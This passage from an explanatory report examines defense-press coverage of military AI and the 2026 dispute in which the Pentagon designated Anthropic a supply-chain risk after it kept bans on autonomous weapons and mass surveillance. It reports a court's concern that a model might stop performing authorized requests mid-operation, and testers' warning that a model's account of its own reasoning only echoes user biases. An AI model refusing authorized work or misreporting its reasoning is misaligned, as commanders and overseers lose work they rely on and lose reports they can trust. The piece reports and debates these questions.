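Signal nevertheless refers to "the success of the mission" after giving the numbers, and reports that Stanley credited this success to digital tools and a willingness to depart from doctrine. The other official on the panel, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency, talked about his agency's AI platform. Signal does not quote the one AI executive on the panel, Shaun Modi of Capitol AI.

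The report is a useful record of what the Pentagon's AI chief chose to tell an audience that included potential suppliers. It identifies the speakers and discloses that AFCEA co-hosted the event. But Signal does not appear to have checked his arithmetic or asked an outside expert about the comparison. Google's employees had worried in 2018 that faster analysis would lead to more strikes, and Stanley now presented more strikes as the achievement. The article doesn't give the number of the 13,000 strikes that hit the wrong target.

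## How did the defense audience judge the companies' safety commitments?

The speakers in Signal's open-access articles worry about whether the AI models the military buys are safe in the sense of being accurate, well tested and secure. They hardly mention another meaning of "safety", the limits a company sets on how the military may use its model. People in the defense world took both sides of the argument over those limits, which happened mostly in court and in other publications after Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026.

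### Does it work?

Signal's harshest warning about generative AI comes from Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University. At AFCEA's TechNet Emergence conference in 2025, she called putting it in a weapon "the dumbest idea I have ever heard," according to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*. She said that during her time in the Navy, 36 fighter pilots died over three years because of problems that testing could have detected. The government had since reduced the organization that does this testing. She didn't want companies putting generative AI into any safety-critical system, least of all one the government could no longer evaluate.

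By August 2026 the Army still didn't know how to do some of that evaluation, though it planned to start deploying a new command system that includes AI in the fiscal year beginning six weeks later. "Evaluating AI is tough," Christopher Nelson of the Army Test and Evaluation Command said in response to an audience question at AFCEA's TechNet Augusta conference, according to AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. He said testers can't just ask a large language model how it reached an answer, because the reply will only validate the biases of the user and the model. His command reports directly to the Army's vice chief of staff and works independently of the people who buy the system, but he still asked the industry that sells such products for a better method, saying he was "all ears."

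Other speakers wanted caution for more ordinary reasons. Brig. Gen. Ray Phariss, who commands Army communications troops in the Pacific, compared AI to Lean Six Sigma, a management method for cutting waste and defects that the Army had "tried to smear" over everything. In AFCEA's *AI Will Affect Every Warfighting Function in Indo-Pacific Command*, an undated conference report, he warned that poor questions or data would produce bad answers and could waste "a lot of time, money and effort". Col. Jared Voneida, a Marine on the same panel, had just said that the command needed AI to identify targets and match weapons to them. Nobody quoted in the article mentions that a bad answer in that work could kill the wrong people.

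Voneida also wanted every command to label its data in a standard way, so that it could "pivot to certain industry partners" when a better tool became available. He was talking about capability, but standard labels would also make it easier to drop a supplier over its usage policy.

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, treated frontier models mainly as a cyber threat in his keynote at TechNet Cyber in June 2026. These models can find and exploit software flaws quickly, so defenders have less time to write a fix and install it across the Pentagon's network. "We cannot do that," he said of his own team, then gestured at the room full of suppliers and said, "We can." The Army had held an exercise with technology companies in April to see how AI agents might fend off continuous cyberattacks during an imagined Pacific crisis, as Axios' *Army turns to tech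 giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported.

Frontier AI companies have safety policies that bear directly on Stanton's problem. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and OpenAI's Trusted Access program applies extra protections to certain models. But AFCEA's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting* doesn't name either company or describe how they restrict their models, and it takes its definition of frontier AI from the chipmaker Nvidia. It does report that President Trump signed an order the same day giving agencies 60 days to build a classified system for evaluating models' cyber capabilities.

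Signal's other recent coverage follows the same pattern. AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026) lists six articles on topics such as command systems, industry partnerships and training software, and none of the headlines or subtitles mentions restrictions set by a supplier. AFCEA's report on Cameron Stanley's August talk about the models on GenAI.mil doesn't mention Claude or explain its absence. Stanley described how far the department still had to go as "absolutely terrifying." Searches for articles about testing tend to find people who care about testing, so these examples probably overstate the pattern somewhat. Still, GovCon Wire, a news site for government contractors, called the Anthropic dispute "the hottest story in GovCon" while promoting an event, and no open-access Signal article devoted to the dispute has turned up.

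### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions in its contracts, on "lethal autonomous warfare" (weapons that attack targets without human intervention) and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would let the military use a model for anything legal. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. This account comes from an appeals court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The American Security Project, a think tank, adds that Hegseth's directive came soon after reports that the military had used Claude in its operation to capture Nicolás Maduro.

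*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon had come to depend on Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that, until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and that staff liked it because it was easy to use.

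On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had never applied the label to an American company. The formal letters followed on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

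At first, contractors couldn't tell what the order covered. The law firm Venable noted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) that Hegseth's post suggested they could do no business at all with Anthropic. On that reading, a shipbuilder that used Claude for payroll would have had to give it up or lose its Navy work. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the official letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so by his account the shipbuilder could keep using it for payroll.

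OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with a larger group to put AI on its classified networks, this time without Anthropic. Reports differ on whether there were seven or eight companies. Live in the Future, a little-known site, lists eight: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

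### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In late August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

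The law at issue in California requires a finding that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it (Willkie, *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Turning down a contract term doesn't seem much like sabotage, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

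Katsas treats a company's limits as a question of whether the product works. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation has a problem if the model stops carrying out requests, whatever the reason. But almost any supplier of regularly updated software could cause the same problem. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

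The petition was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Unless it does, the designation under the 2018 act stands despite Anthropic's win in California.

### Who should set the limits?

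The Pentagon's supporters base their case on democratic accountability, since voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that "no company should be able to dictate the terms of war". This argument was strongest when Claude was the only model in the classified cloud, because a refusal could have left troops without a replacement.

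The best reply is that Anthropic declined to sell two uses of its product, which is different from deciding how the United States fights. The Pentagon was free to look for those uses elsewhere, and this became much easier after the May agreements. Thayer also says that setting the terms of war is a job for the federal government, "including Congress", but "any lawful use" came from a directive by Hegseth, and Congress had not voted on it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* calls on lawmakers to act.

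The Washington Examiner commentary *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argued that Anthropic was fighting for something it already had, because the Pentagon itself insisted that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and a contract limited to lawful uses would rule it out. But if that is right, the Pentagon would have given up little by writing the ban into the contract. The argument also depends on what counts as surveillance. If an agency can lawfully buy Americans' location records from data brokers, "any lawful use" would let it run all of them through an AI model. And the argument doesn't work for autonomous weapons, because Pentagon policy already allowed them after a special review.

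Amodei defended Anthropic's position by arguing that AI-driven mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person. Officials can reply that judging reliability is the customer's job. The Pentagon knows far more about combat than Anthropic, and it has its own testers and review procedures. But Cummings had told an AFCEA audience that this testing capacity was shrinking, and Nelson later said that his command was in "uncharted territory". Their comments support Anthropic's position on weapons better than the Pentagon's, though neither was discussing the company, and Cummings wanted the government to restrain AI companies, the reverse of what Anthropic was attempting.

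Better technology would weaken the reliability argument, but it would make the surveillance problem worse. A more accurate model can track more people.

OpenAI maintained that it could keep similar principles in its agreement. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, endorsed "appropriate human judgment" at a conference in April, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026). Her wording closely resembles the undefined standard in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. If OpenAI means the same thing by it, it has accepted the military's existing rule and added little of its own. Baker also said that AI could end up "revolutionizing the targeting cycle", but that no large language model, including ChatGPT, is foolproof. In OpenAI's defense, a company that keeps its contract can still build safeguards and argue with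 its customer, which Anthropic can no longer do in most of the Pentagon.

Some Google employees objected in a 2026 letter that a company can't monitor how the military uses its models for classified work. Their point applies to both Anthropic's prohibitions and OpenAI's principles, since a limit is hard to enforce when nobody at the company can see what users ask the model. Staff with security clearances might help. The National Security Agency was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to get Mythos working for intelligence purposes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Small Wars Journal (2026). However, installing a model is different from auditing its use, and the report didn't establish whether the agency was using Mythos to attack other countries' networks.

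Neither side's contract language would satisfy Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized the 2025 awards, because a use can be lawful and permitted by the company but still rely on a system that nobody has tested properly.

### Disagreement within the defense world

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was working closely with a company that the department's leadership had declared a security risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". According to Breaking Defense (2026), he argued in May that Anthropic was replaceable and that Mythos was "just slightly ahead" of similar models coming from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

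The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline for replacing Claude, which passed on September 2. About a week later, officials had moved 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish within weeks. Moving that much work in six months supports Michael's view that the military could manage without Anthropic, but the missed deadline shows that the switch wasn't easy.

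Suppliers had a more selfish reason to care. Few will be asked to help build an autonomous weapon, but many negotiate contract terms with the Pentagon, and a company had just lost its place in the supply chain for refusing one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

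Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument to the appeals court in October, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. All three served Democratic presidents, though the group says its members served in administrations of both parties. The officials called the security rationale a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the punishment on social media before producing a formal justification. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they also said the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a mass surveillance capability or how it could use one lawfully. The court's majority had already found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion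 about the risk.

Anthropic also faced criticism that had less to do with the contract. An essay in Small Wars Journal, a military affairs site, accused the company of "selective ethics". It argued that Anthropic had taken a stand on weapons and surveillance while developing technology that could put millions of people out of work before anyone had prepared for it. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't help a procurement officer judge whether either prohibition was a good idea.

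Months before the dispute, the Defense One commentary *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) proposed a more cooperative approach, in which the Pentagon would work with AI companies to decide which requests a model should block, redirect or immediately report to a commander. The rules would vary by mission, since an office program and a command system carry different risks. The military would help write the limits and know about them before an operation began, which would partly address the fear that Katsas later described.
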